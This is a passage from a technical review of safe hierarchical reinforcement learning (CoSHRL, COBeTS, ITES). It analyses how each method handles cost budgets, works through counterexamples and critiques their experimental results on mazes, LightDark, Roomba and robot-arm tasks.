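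Even with perfect estimates, the pseudocode can miss a valid route, because the tree keeps only the shortest route to each node that passes the test. Suppose the robot has to go through a middle room to reach its goal, with a cost limit of 10. It can enter the middle room by a short passage at a cost of 7 or by a long passage at no cost, and the only way on from there costs 6. The long passage gives a total of 6, which is within the limit. But the short passage's cost of 7 is also within the limit, so the tree keeps that route and discards the long one. Going on to the goal would then bring the total to 13, so the planner rejects every connection to the goal. More samples don't help, because each new node in the middle room also gets the short route.

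If the search finds the long passage first, it can reach the goal at a cost of 6. But when it later finds the short passage, it switches the middle room to the shorter route. It checks the cost of getting to the middle room but not the cost of the routes that continue from there, so the route to the goal stays in the tree, now at a cost of 13.

This example shows that the planner can output a route that violates the constraint, although Lu and colleagues say that their checks prevent this. The planner could avoid the second fault by returning each route as it was when recorded. To fix the first, it could keep several routes to a node, such as a short one and a low-cost one. Without that change, the claim of asymptotic optimality needs an extra assumption that excludes such maps.

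### Mazes with walls and hazards

In the experiments, the agent was a point that had to find its way around walls in two-dimensional mazes. The first maze had no hazards, so it tested only whether planning helps over long distances. Lu and colleagues compared CoSHRL with a flat goal-reaching policy and with SORB (Search on the Replay Buffer), an earlier planner that builds a fixed graph over the states and finds the shortest path in it, ignoring cost. Both planners used 1,000 nodes or iterations. In 100 trials at each of four distances, CoSHRL always reached the goal, and its lead over SORB grew with distance. Its paths were also shorter.

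Another maze had two hazardous areas on the left side. The agent started in the bottom left room and had to reach the top right, and the direct route passed through a hazard. Each step in a hazard cost exactly 1. With limits of 4, 7 and 10, the method reached the goal in nearly 100% of trials and exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of trials, respectively. Lu and colleagues suggest that errors in the cost estimates may grow as the path through the hazard gets longer.

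The flat methods did much worse. SAC-Lagrangian, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and WCSAC, which limits CVaR, almost never reached the goal, but even the flat policy without a cost constraint succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials. The length of the task therefore explains much of the failure, and the comparison shows little about how well each method handles constraints. A planner that limits only the mean cost of a route would have been a more useful baseline.

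A further test made the costs random. Each step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the limit was 10:

| Limit applies to | Average cost over that fraction | Average cost over the worst tenth | Runs above 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% of runs | 8.47 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.8 |
| Worst half | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.6 |
| Worst tenth | 12.11 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
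| No limit (SORB) | – | 15.14 | 30.5% | 53.0 |

Making the limit stricter reduced severe overruns and added less than one step per trip. But the strictest setting exceeded its limit by 21%. Lu and colleagues call this a slight violation and attribute it to the finite list of cost values, which represents long tails poorly. Chance may also have contributed, because they ran each experiment 100 times, so the average for the worst tenth covers only about ten runs.

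SORB ignores cost, yet its average cost was 8.06, so it would have satisfied a limit of 10 on expected cost. Only the stricter limits tested the constraint. The steps' costs were also independent by design, so these results don't show how the planner would perform when one event affects several segments.

### A new limit without new training

To change the limit, an engineer only has to run the search again, because V and the cost distributions describe how the lower level moves between two points and don't depend on d. The engineer can change the risk level α, the start and the goal in the same way. In the maze, the agent used the same trained policy for all three limits. With a higher limit, its paths cut deeper into the hazard and became shorter, and on the project page it avoids the hazard completely at a limit of 1. The page also shows an example with a limit of 0 in ViZDoom, where the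 agent sees images instead of coordinates.

CoSHRL's lower level does not take the cost limit as an input, so a new limit cannot give it inputs unlike those in its training, as can happen with a policy conditioned on the limit. The disadvantage is that it behaves the same way between two waypoints whether the limit is 4 or 400.

### A lower level that never learns caution

The search can steer the cleaning robot around a group of people by placing a waypoint to one side, but it cannot make the robot slow down as it passes them or wait for them to leave. This is because a waypoint in these mazes is only a position, and the lower level has learned to reach it as fast as it can.

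This can make a feasible limit look infeasible, as with the crossing option that never waits by the lift. Suppose every route to an office leads through two doorways, and each costs 6 at full speed but 1 if the robot waits for a gap between people. With a limit of 10, the search returns no route because every route it finds costs 12, although a cautious lower level could make the trip at a cost of 2.

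Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the lower level cautious by taking an ordinary goal-reaching policy and training it further with a Lagrange multiplier that penalises cost. The waypoints come from a SORB-style graph that omits any connection whose predicted cost exceeds a threshold.

On the hardest problems on their two-dimensional map, a single agent had these average costs:

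| | Original policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| No waypoints | 3.98 | 4.19 |
| Waypoints from the full graph (SORB) | 4.05 | – |
| Waypoints from the graph without costly connections | – | 3.09 |

Caution alone did not reduce the cost, and the pruned graph probably accounts for most of the improvement. A result for the pruned graph with the original policy would settle the question, but Feng and colleagues' table does not include one. The standard deviations, at about 4, are also larger than any of the differences. With 20 agents the reduction was clearer, from 11.96 to 8.36. The map may offer little opportunity for caution between waypoints, since an agent can avoid a hazard by going around it.

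Their planner also lacks CoSHRL's main advantage. It tests connections one at a time, so with a threshold of 2 per connection, a route with eight connections could cost up to 16. The predicted costs are for the original policy, but the cautious policy controls the agent. If the cautious policy incurs lower costs, as intended, the planner may remove connections that the agent could have used safely.

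Other recent work offers lower levels that could suit CoSHRL better. The policies in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learn to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. In two deterministic tests, they took longer, smoother paths that incurred less cost than the other methods, and they reached the goal about as often or more often. *A Hierarchical Approach for Tractor-trailer Motion Planning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph search for waypoints with a lower level trained by a primal-dual method, the family that includes Lagrange multipliers. *Task-driven Risk-bounded Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Based on Iterative Refinement* (2024) pairs a risk-bounded planner with basic movements that keep improving. Gorbov and colleagues train both levels under a limit on the episode's total cost.

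A designer could teach the lower level several fixed styles, such as fast and cautious, and learn a cost distribution for each, so that the limit could still be changed without retraining. The search would then choose both a waypoint and a style for every segment. In the example with two doorways, it could choose the cautious style for at least one of them, for a total of 7 or less. But it would have to keep more than the shortest route to each node, because otherwise it would discard the cautious style in favor of the fast one wherever both are within the limit at that point.

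### Following a plan made in advance

CoSHRL plans from cost estimates learned before the journey, and Lu and colleagues describe no replanning on the way. Suppose the robot expects a cost of 4 on the first half of a route and 5 on the second, with a limit of 10. If the first half actually costs 9, the robot continues to the next waypoint as planned and ends with a total of about 14, even if a longer route from there would have added no cost.

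The components for replanning already exist. After each segment, the planner could search again from the current state with the remaining budget of 1 unit, without retraining anything. Feng and colleagues note that SORB can run open-loop, without feedback during the journey, or closed-loop, with feedback. Otte and Frazzoli's *RRTX*, a planner from the same family as RRT*, keeps repairing its search graph while the robot moves, so it can respond when obstacles appear, disappear or move. RRTX would need a cost test before it could enforce a budget.

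Replanning under a CVaR limit also requires deciding what the robot should do after an unlucky start. If the robot has 1 unit of its cost limit left and every remaining route costs at least 3, the search finds no valid plan. But the run may still be acceptable, because a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs allows some runs to exceed 10. The designer could have the robot take the lowest-cost remaining route, or stop if it can do so safely.

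## Planning over options with a running budget when the state is uncertain

CoSHRL plans the whole route before the robot moves. Constrained Options Belief Tree Search (COBeTS), the planner that Jamgochian and colleagues present in *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning*, instead searches again whenever an option ends, using the remaining budget. Engineers write its options by hand, and it needs a model that can simulate the results of the robot's actions. The work is still relevant to agents that learn, because Jamgochian and colleagues state the conditions options must satisfy for the whole episode to stay within its limit.

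### Beliefs and tree search

COBeTS is for robots that can't observe their exact state. The robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it after every action and observation. Suppose the cleaning robot assigns a 30% chance to a crowd being around the corner, then detects voices and raises this to 70%. If passing a crowd costs 10 and an empty corridor costs nothing, the expected cost of turning the corner rises from 3 to 7. A CMDP with this uncertainty is called a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). The limit still applies to the expected total cost.

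Monte Carlo tree search chooses actions by simulating possible futures. In a CPOMDP, the tree's nodes are beliefs the robot might reach. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) divides each iteration into four stages: the search follows promising branches, adds a new node, simulates the rest of the episode from there, and updates the averages along the path.

Searching over options makes the tree much smaller. With 7 actions and 3 possible observations per step, looking 10 steps ahead gives 21¹⁰ branches, or about 17 trillion. If each option lasts 5 steps, the same horizon takes two decisions, so 7 options with 3 possible outcomes each give 21² = 441 branches, and 28 options give 7,056.

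### Choosing an option and charging for it

When the robot needs a new option, COBeTS runs many simulations from the current belief b:

1. At each node, the search picks the option ω with the highest Q(b, ω) − λQ_C(b, ω) + κ√(log N(b) / N(b, ω)). Q and Q_C are the average simulated reward and cost from there to the end of the search horizon, λ is the multiplier, and N counts visits. The last term favours options that the search has rarely tried.
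2. It simulates the option until the option stops, updating the belief at every step and adding up the discounted reward and cost.
3. It continues from the resulting belief or, if that belief is new to the tree, estimates the rest with a simple default policy. It then updates the averages.
4. It adjusts λ by comparing the remaining budget with the expected cost of the option that looks best at the root.

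After the last simulation, the robot starts the option with the highest Q among those whose Q_C fits within the remaining budget. The pseudocode includes no fallback for when none does.

The multiplier comes from *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018), whose planner searches over primitive actions. That planner can also choose at random between equally good actions to use the full budget, whereas COBeTS returns a single option. In the earlier example, where the direct crossing costs 14, the patient one costs 4 and the limit is 10, COBeTS would choose the patient crossing every evening and leave 6 units unused.

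While the option runs, the robot updates its remaining budget B after each primitive action a:

B ← max(0, (B − C(b, a)) / γ).

Here C(b, a) is the expected cost of the action under the current belief, and the division by γ adjusts for discounting, as before. If the robot turns the corner with a 70% belief in a crowd, it subtracts 7 from its budget, whether or not the crowd is there. COBeTS makes the whole remaining budget available to the next option, whereas the learned allocations described earlier divide the budget in advance.

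### What the proof requires of each option

Write H for the discounted cost charged so far and t for the number of steps taken, so that B = (d − H)/γᵗ. Jamgochian and colleagues call an option locally feasible if

K(b, ω) ≤ B,

where K is the cost-to-go. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding H to both sides gives

H + γᵗK(b, ω) ≤ d,

so the cost charged so far plus the expected cost still to come is within the limit. They conclude that if every option is locally feasible for the budget that COBeTS assigns it, the whole policy satisfies the CPOMDP's constraint. This should hold however early the search stops, because a poor search can then only choose among safe options.

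For example, let γ = 1 and d = 10, and suppose the robot must cross the corridor twice. A fast crossing always costs 6 and a slow one 3. If the robot starts with a fast crossing, it has 4 units of budget left, so the next crossing must be slow and the total is 9.

The argument needs more care when an option's cost depends on what the robot sees. Jamgochian and colleagues informally describe a locally feasible option as one that satisfies its budget "while it is in control", but K also includes the cost of every later option. Suppose the robot discovers partway through a crossing whether the corridor is crowded. The crossing costs 2 if the corridor is quiet and 14 if crowded, with equal probability, so its own expected cost is 8. After a quiet crossing, the robot has 8 units left and spends them all on its next option, for a total of 10. After a crowded one, it has nothing left and docks at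 no cost, for a total of 14. The average is 12, although each option's own expected cost was within its assigned budget.

The formal condition excludes this plan, because K for the first crossing is 12. But to calculate K, the planner must know which options the robot will choose later. If the planner's first search includes a second option that costs only 2, it calculates K as 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9 and approves the crossing. After a quiet crossing, the robot searches again, finds 8 units available and picks a more rewarding option that costs 8. Each choice passes its test when the robot makes it, but the average cost is still 12. The theorem therefore requires K to reflect what the robot will actually do, including any replanning.

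A stronger condition closes this gap. If no option ever charges more than its assigned budget, whatever the robot observes on the way, then H can't exceed d on any run. Each charge is the expected cost of a step given what the robot knows, so the average real cost equals the average charge and is also at most d. This holds even if the robot replans. To meet the condition, the robot would have to turn back from the crossing before the option's charge passed 10, and it would always need a zero-cost option, such as docking, for when the budget runs out.

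Without such options, COBeTS satisfies the limit only as the number of simulations grows. Jamgochian and colleagues suggest monitoring the robot and replanning when it is about to violate the limit, but acknowledge that by then the robot may already be in a state with no safe way out.

### A stricter limit than the original one

The running budget also changes the problem the robot solves. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that can drive through either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of rocks, which would cost 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The cost limit is 5. A sensor that is right 80% of the time checks tunnel A first. The expected cost of tunnel A is then 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. Always driving through A costs 5 on average, which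 is within the limit, so a CPOMDP planner may send the rover in even when the sensor reports rocks.

With a running budget, the rover still has 5 units after the reading, so it avoids tunnel A if the reading is bad. This lowers its expected cost at the start to 1, but it gives up some reward. Lee and colleagues explain that a limit on average cost would require a different update, which sets the new budget to the plan's expected cost from the new belief. The rover would then have 8 units after a bad reading and 2 after a good one. When the plan doesn't randomise, however, their pseudocode subtracts the expected cost of the step, as COBeTS does.

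Ho and colleagues require the plan to stay within the running budget at every belief it might reach, which prevents the replanning problem described above. In a simplified version of the cave, a standard planner earned 12.0 but overran the running budget in 51% of trials. When it replanned at every step, it had no overruns but earned only 6.1, because it chose its first action assuming it would later accept tunnel A at any risk. Their planner earned 10.0 with no overruns. COBeTS may have the same inconsistency as the standard planner, since its search uses one multiplier for all future beliefs but the robot must later choose within a fixed remaining budget. Ho and colleagues' planner works offline with primitive actions and slows down on larger problems.

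### Results on four simulated tasks

Jamgochian and colleagues compared COBeTS with CPFT-DPW and CPOMCPOW, two planners that search over primitive actions with a Lagrange multiplier. They used four tasks:

- In LightDark, a robot on a line has to stop within 1 unit of position 0. It starts near position 2, with a standard deviation of 2, and can see its position well only near a light at 10. Each step beyond 12 costs 1. The robot has seven primitive actions and four types of option: one heads for the goal and the others find the robot's position with varying degrees of caution.
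- In Spillpoint, the planner injects carbon dioxide into rock of uncertain shape, and leaks incur a cost. It has 11 options: five single actions, five that inject some gas and take measurements, and one that fills the site cautiously and ends the episode.
- In two Roomba tasks, a vacuum robot that doesn't know its starting position must reach a goal without crossing a forbidden region. It senses either collisions with walls or, through a noisy lidar, the distance to the wall ahead. One of its options has a barrier function around the forbidden region.

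The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets:

| Task | Runs | Cost limit | COBeTS | CPFT-DPW | CPOMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 100 | 0.1 | 68.6 (0.027) | 5.9 (0.000) | −9.2 (0.032) |
| Spillpoint | 10 | 0.000001 | 3.40 (0.000) | 1.50 (0.000) | 1.51 (0.00001) |
| Roomba, collisions | 50 | 0.1 | 5.73 (0.038) | −4.76 (0.036) | −3.76 (0.000) |
| Roomba, lidar | 50 | 0.1 | 5.23 (0.020) | −4.57 (0.000) | −4.55 (0.000) |

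COBeTS earned the most reward on every task and kept its average cost within the limit. In the Roomba tasks, the flat planners couldn't search far enough ahead to find out where they were and then reach the goal, so they wandered.

These averages don't show how often individual runs exceeded the limit. For the Roomba that senses collisions, the margin of error on the cost is ±0.038, the same size as the average. If the margin is a standard error, 49 runs with no cost and one with a cost of 1.9, which is 19 times the limit, would produce these figures.

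Jamgochian and colleagues tested the guarantee on LightDark by giving COBeTS only the option that heads for the goal and two cautious options for finding the agent's position. COBeTS kept its average cost within the limit even with very few simulations, while CPFT-DPW needed many more. The researchers say these options are feasible from the initial belief, but the proof also requires feasibility at every later decision.

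The comparison with flat planners favours COBeTS because its options contain much of the solution. On LightDark, a good plan is to find the robot's position safely and then head for the goal, and each of these steps is a single option. Flat planners can also score higher than they do in the table. Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, report a reward of 30.3 for CPOMCPOW on a version of LightDark with the same limit and number of actions, though this is still less than half of what COBeTS earned.

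### Expected charges and real costs

A robot that deducts only the expected cost of each action from its budget can appear to stay within the budget while its actual cost far exceeds it. Suppose a crossing costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and the robot can't tell in advance which it will be. The robot deducts 2 per crossing, so a budget of 10 allows five crossings. Their average total cost is 10, but the worst case is 100. The robot doesn't correct the deduction even if it notices that a crossing was costly.

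If the robot subtracted the actual cost from its budget, it would stop after the first costly crossing, so the total could never exceed 20. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) presents a planner that does this for a traveller with limited time. After each leg, the planner subtracts the actual time spent and searches again, limiting the probability of running out of time. This is possible because a traveller can read a clock, whereas a robot may not know that it has brushed past someone.

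The charge also depends on the model. If the chance of a costly crossing is 10% in the model but 30% in reality, the planner still charges 10 for five crossings, but they cost 30 on average. More simulations would not reveal the error, because they all use the same model.

### Plans that the options leave out

As in fully observed problems, a poor set of options can rule out good plans. If the LightDark robot had only the option that heads for the goal, it would move its estimated position to 0 and stop. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be within 1 unit of the goal only about 38% of the time. Stopping there earns 100 and stopping elsewhere loses 100, so it would lose about 23 on average. It would almost never incur a cost, so the running budget would not reveal the problem.

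In another LightDark test, COBeTS still found good plans when it had many more options than the seven primitive actions, including options that executed three random actions. But these random options were added to the set, so the test doesn't show how well COBeTS would do with random options alone.

Jamgochian and colleagues call having to write low-level policies by hand a significant limitation and suggest that language models could write them. Later work produces extended actions automatically. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) describes learned action sequences that guide a tree search. The search still tries every primitive action with some probability, so a bad sequence can slow it down but can't permanently prevent it from finding a good plan. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) discusses ROP-RAS3, a planner that generates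 its extended actions with fast motion planning. The robot executes these actions without feedback, so it couldn't turn back if a corridor proved crowded, which an option with a budget may need to do.

### Better constraints inside the search

Other successors change how the search handles the constraint. Stocco and colleagues replace the single multiplier on cost with a separate one for each history in the tree, because a single multiplier can be too high for one decision and too low for the next. In one of their tests, an agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. With one multiplier, the value settled low and the agent opened a door immediately. With separate multipliers, the value was higher at the start than later, so the agent listened first. The share of runs over budget fell from 59% to 27%, but the average reward also fell, from −4.8 to −16.2. The original planner's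 average cost was 0.66, well below the limit of 0.9, even though most of its runs exceeded that limit. The new method searches over primitive actions, but the same change should be possible for options. It offers no guarantee if the search stops early.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) presents a planner that deletes actions from the search tree as soon as a sampled belief shows them to be unsafe, so at any moment the tree contains only actions that have passed every check so far. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) limits the probability of failure instead of the expected cost, and estimates that probability with a neural network during the search.

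Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, use separate controllers for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe, instead of handling all three in one search. They argue that safety requires quick reactions, while reaching a goal requires looking far ahead. The safety controller applies a control barrier function to the belief, can correct every action, and bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state over a finite period. In simulation and on a space-robotics platform, their system was safer and succeeded more often than existing constrained planners. However, the system enforces a state-wise constraint, so a robot that must also limit its total cost would still need a running budget.

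## ITES and safety at both levels

COBeTS needs a simulator and hand-written options. ITES, which Gorbov and colleagues present in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the simulator with a learned world model and the options with a learned lower-level policy. The upper level sets subgoals, the lower level learns to reach them, and the world model predicts where the lower level's actions will lead. Both levels have safety terms in their training, so the agent should learn to choose safe subgoals and reach them safely.

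### Scoring a subgoal

ITES extends HRAC, a two-level method that trains its upper level to choose subgoals within k steps of the agent. In the harder tasks k is 20, so an episode of 500 steps contains 25 subgoals. In the mazes a subgoal is a position, and the lower level's reward at each step is the negative of the agent's distance to that position.

During training, the upper level learns to pick the subgoal g in state s that minimises

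L(upper) = −Q(s, g) + β₁A(s, g) − β₂ safe(g, s) + λK(s, g).

The weights β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers that the researchers chose by experiment. The four terms work as follows:

- Q(s, g) is the expected reward for the whole task, so a more rewarding subgoal has a lower loss.
- A(s, g) is a penalty on subgoals that are too far away. A neural network places states on a learned map, and its training pulls states within k steps of each other to a distance of at most 1 and pushes other pairs at least 1.2 apart.
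- safe(g, s) is the probability that the subgoal is a safe place. A second network, the cost model, learns to estimate it from a balanced set of safe and unsafe states.
- K(s, g) is the cost-to-go, which an upper-level cost critic learns from the cost of each k-step trip, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier.

In the main tests, each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the cost model could label each place safe or unsafe. Gorbov and colleagues instead use the model's predicted probability that a place is unsafe, because this steers subgoals away from the border of a dangerous area, where the model is less certain.

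Gorbov and colleagues added the cost critic because of the safe but unreachable subgoals mentioned earlier. For example, suppose β₂ = 4 and λ = 0.2, and the cleaning robot can choose between two subgoals, both close enough for A to be zero. One is behind a group of people, with an expected reward of 12, a safety probability of 0.95 and a cost-to-go of 20. The other is on the near side, with an expected reward of 10, a safety probability of 0.9 and a cost-to-go of 6. Without the critic, their losses are −15.8 and −13.6, so the robot chooses the subgoal behind the group. With the critic, the losses are −11.8 and −12.4, so it stays on the near side.

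### Imagining the route

To make the route safe as well, the lower level checks its own behaviour in the world model while it trains. From the present state, the lower-level policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state, the policy proposes another action from there, and so on for n steps. The number n is random, with every value from 1 to k − 1 equally likely. The cost model then rates the last imagined state sₙ, and the lower level minimises

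L(lower) = −Q_L(s, a, g) − β₃ safe(sₙ, s),

where Q_L is the expected reward for approaching the subgoal and β₃ is another fixed weight.

Rating one random imagined step avoids long calculations and gives the right answer on average over many updates. When Gorbov and colleagues rated every imagined state instead, training became less stable and the agent less safe. They attribute this to gradients that grew out of control and prediction errors that accumulated over 10 to 20 imagined steps.

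That average gives each unsafe step a fixed penalty. With k = 20 there are 19 possible values of n, so each unsafe step on the route lowers the average safety by 1/19. In the mazes β₃ is 6, so the penalty is 6/19, or about 0.32. The lower level's reward is minus the distance to the subgoal, so it loses 1 per step if it stops one unit short. If the subgoal lies inside a dangerous area, the lower level therefore does better to enter the area and stay there than to wait outside, one unit from the subgoal. As in HiLiTE, the lower level's penalty for cost doesn't depend on the remaining budget.

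Before ITES, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the near Future* used a short look ahead to make flat policies safer, heavily penalising unsafe imagined trajectories. Its method guarantees that the agent can avoid unsafe states under certain assumptions, including a sufficiently accurate model. ITES has no such guarantee. Its world model averages the predictions of several small networks trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average next state. If a robot on a wet floor is equally likely to skid half a metre to the left or to the right, and there is a hazard on each side, the model predicts that the robot will go straight ahead, which looks safe.

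The simple model saves training time. In the mazes, ITES trained in 24 hours, while SafeDreamer, a flat method with a larger world model, took 72 hours on the same graphics card for the same number of steps.

### What the multiplier compares with the limit

The multiplier λ is the only part of either loss that responds to the cost limit d. Its update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K(s, g) − d).

At the first subgoal of an episode, K is the expected cost of the whole episode, and a CMDP requires comparing that cost with d. At later subgoals, K covers only the rest of the episode, but ITES still compares it with the full limit. If the limit is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 20 and expects another 15, ITES compares 15 with 25 and detects no violation, although the expected total is 35. A policy that took the remaining budget as an input would compare 15 with the remaining 5.

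This can make λ fall when it should rise. The formula doesn't specify which states the update uses. If the states are drawn at random from stored episodes, as is common for methods that train on past experience, most of them are well past the start. Suppose an episode has 25 trips, each with a cost of 1.6, for a total of 40. The cost-to-go is 40 at the first subgoal and 1.6 at the last, and it averages 20.8. That is below the limit of 25, so λ falls on average even though the agent is exceeding the limit by 15.

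Discounting adds a smaller error in the same direction. Gorbov and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 per subgoal for the upper level. If the cost critic uses that factor, a cost of 28 spread evenly over 25 trips counts as about 25.

### Two mazes and a robot arm

Gorbov and colleagues built three long tasks to test ITES. In two of them, a simulated ant with eight motorised joints walks through a maze for up to 500 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. The cost limit is 25 in a C-shaped maze and 200 in a W-shaped one, which allows the ant to spend 40% of a full episode near walls. In the third task, a robot arm with seven joints has 100 steps to push an object to a target. Every step the object spends in a hazardous zone incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is 25.

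The baselines in the table are all flat. SafeDreamer plans in its world model, CUP and FOCOPS use approximations of the cost constraint to update the policy, and the rest add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard algorithm. One of these also trains on easier intermediate targets after a failure. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average cost of an episode, over five training runs:

| Method | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | Pusher (limit 25) |
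|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 0.88; 15.2 ± 17.3 | 0.35; 183 ± 16.5 | 0.42; 12.8 ± 0.87 |
| SafeDreamer | 0; 13 | 0; 216.3 | 0; 6.7 |
| CUP | 0; 6.8 | 0; 103.5 | 0.01; 46.1 |
| FOCOPS | 0; 19.4 | 0; 141 | 0; 55.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.2; 41.2 | 0; 105 | 0; 51.3 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 0.13; 133.5 | 0; 128.7 | 0.05; 54.7 |
| TD3-Lagrangian with easier targets | 0.38; 83.6 | 0.05; 154 | – |

ITES had the highest success rate on every task, and its average cost was always within the limit. In the C-shaped maze, three flat methods also met the limit but never reached the goal because, as Gorbov and colleagues explain, the agents stood still. Low cost is therefore a poor measure of safe behaviour unless the agent also completes the task.

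The researchers attribute the flat policies' failures to the reward, which measures the straight-line distance to the goal. To get round a wall, the ant must first accept a lower reward, and a flat agent that pursues immediate reward gets stuck. A flat agent without a cost limit might get stuck as well, but the comparison doesn't include one, so the failures don't show that cost constraints are too hard for flat policies.

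Gorbov and colleagues claim too much in the preprint's abstract when they write that ITES consistently met the budget across training runs. In the C-shaped maze, the average cost was 15.2 with a standard deviation of 17.3, so one standard deviation above the average is 32.5, which exceeds the limit of 25. If that is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have had an average cost above the limit, because five costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above 13.6. For example, four runs at about 7.5 and one at about 46 would give these figures.

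In the abstract of the journal version, Gorbov and colleagues claim only that mean episodic costs stayed below the budgets, which fits the table. They also mention a success rate that counts only episodes within the limit. This measure is more useful because separate averages for success and cost don't show how often the agent achieved both. With an average cost of 15.2, up to 61% of episodes could have reached the limit of 25.

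It is also unclear how much the limit influenced the results. ITES incurred only about half of the allowed cost with the robot arm and about 60% in the C-shaped maze, so λ may have fallen close to zero by the end of training, leaving the fixed weights β₂ and β₃ to keep the cost down almost by themselves. Training the same agent with several limits would have tested this, but the researchers used one limit per task. If the fixed weights are mainly what keeps the cost down, an engineer who changes the limit d will also have to choose new weights.

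### Removing one level's safety terms

The researchers trained two reduced versions of ITES in the C-shaped maze. The version with safety terms only at the lower level had a substantially higher cost than the full method. This makes sense if the upper level can place subgoals right beside a wall, since the lower level's penalty of 0.32 per unsafe step is too low to keep the ant away from those subgoals. In the version with safety terms only at the upper level, cost varied more, because the ant could still break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. Adding the lower-level term reduced both the cost and its variation.

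Gorbov and colleagues also built a hierarchical baseline, HRAC-LAG, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's upper level but has no cost model or world model. In the C-shaped maze, they report similar success rates for ITES, HRAC-LAG and the original HRAC, between 0.89 and 0.93, although their table gives 0.88 for ITES. ITES reduced cost violations by 42% compared with HRAC-LAG, which they attribute to ITES's learned models, since HRAC-LAG had to rely on noisy cost estimates. If the 42% refers to the final cost, HRAC-LAG's cost was about 26, just above the limit.

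HRAC-LAG is the most informative baseline because comparing it with ITES shows what the learned models add to an ordinary constrained hierarchy. It also weakens the case against multipliers, because with only an upper-level multiplier it reached the goal about as often as ITES did, whereas flat agents with a multiplier rarely reached it. Most of the gain in success therefore seems to come from the hierarchy, and the safety terms mainly reduce the cost.

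With the robot arm, ITES had an 18% higher success rate than HRAC, which ignores cost. The safety penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, although such a penalty would normally be expected to reduce success. The researchers suggest that the cost served as an additional training signal.

Another test compared ITES with a flat policy that used the same kind of imagined check on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a small robot drives to a goal past hazardous zones. The flat policy incurred a much higher cost. Gorbov and colleagues attribute this to its check covering only 10 steps, because the world model's predictions became unreliable over longer periods. But ITES also has a cost critic that estimates cost through the end of the episode. Giving the flat policy such a critic would have shown whether the hierarchy caused the difference.

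The researchers also tested the cost critic on PointGoal1, but this is a poor test of their reason for adding it. The robot can drive through the hazardous zones in PointGoal1, so it can still reach a subgoal behind one. In a maze, the upper level could pick a subgoal on the other side of a wall, which is the kind of mistake the critic is meant to prevent.

### Unsafe steps during training

Gorbov and colleagues present ITES as a method for safe exploration, in which the agent should respect the constraint while it learns. But the cost model can detect danger only after the agent has encountered it. Training begins with 30,000 random steps, at least 60 episodes in the C-shaped maze, during which nothing steers the agent away from hazards. Afterwards, the cost model detects only 20–30% of the maze's dangerous states. It becomes reasonably accurate after about 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000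 episodes.

These early mistakes do no harm in simulation, but a real cleaning robot would come too close to people throughout its first weeks or months of work. Its engineers would have to pretrain it in simulation or add a separate safeguard, such as a barrier function.

The ant's learning may also be specific to one maze. The ant observes its own coordinates and joints but not the walls, so the cost model has to memorise which coordinates are dangerous. If a wall moved, the model would have to learn them again. In Safety Gym, the robot has a lidar-like sensor that detects nearby hazards, so the cost model can learn to predict danger from the sensor readings, wherever the hazards are.

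### Simpler tasks

ITES also earned more reward than FOCOPS, a flat method, on Safety Gym tasks that flat methods can learn. With a cost limit of 40, ITES earned a reward of 19.6 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 32.8. FOCOPS, the best flat method that met the limit, earned 15.0 at a cost of 33.7. On CarGoal1, where the robot steers like a car, ITES earned 18.3 and FOCOPS 15.2. The cost of ITES also varied far less on CarGoal1, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 93.5 for FOCOPS. FOCOPS therefore had some very high costs despite its acceptable average.

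ITES had a smaller advantage in a version of PointGoal1 that rewards the robot only for reaching the goal. It scored 8.6, while two flat methods, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian, scored 7.6 and 6.9, although Gorbov and colleagues say that simple flat methods can't learn this task. They cite CUP and TD3-Lagrangian, which scored 1.8 and 0.07. FOCOPS scored 12% lower than ITES, and its cost was 32% lower.

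The limit of 40 is fairly generous, since earlier work on Safety Gym used 25. ITES's final cost would have met a limit of 25 on CarGoal1 but exceeded it on both versions of PointGoal1. However, the agents trained with a limit of 40 and might have incurred less cost if they had trained with a lower one.

### Other methods with safe subgoals

Gorbov and colleagues say they built HRAC-LAG because the literature had no other fully trainable methods that combine safety with a hierarchy. They discuss three earlier methods but exclude all of them from the main comparison. One is the Lyapunov-based planner of Xiong and colleagues, which needs the true positions of obstacles.

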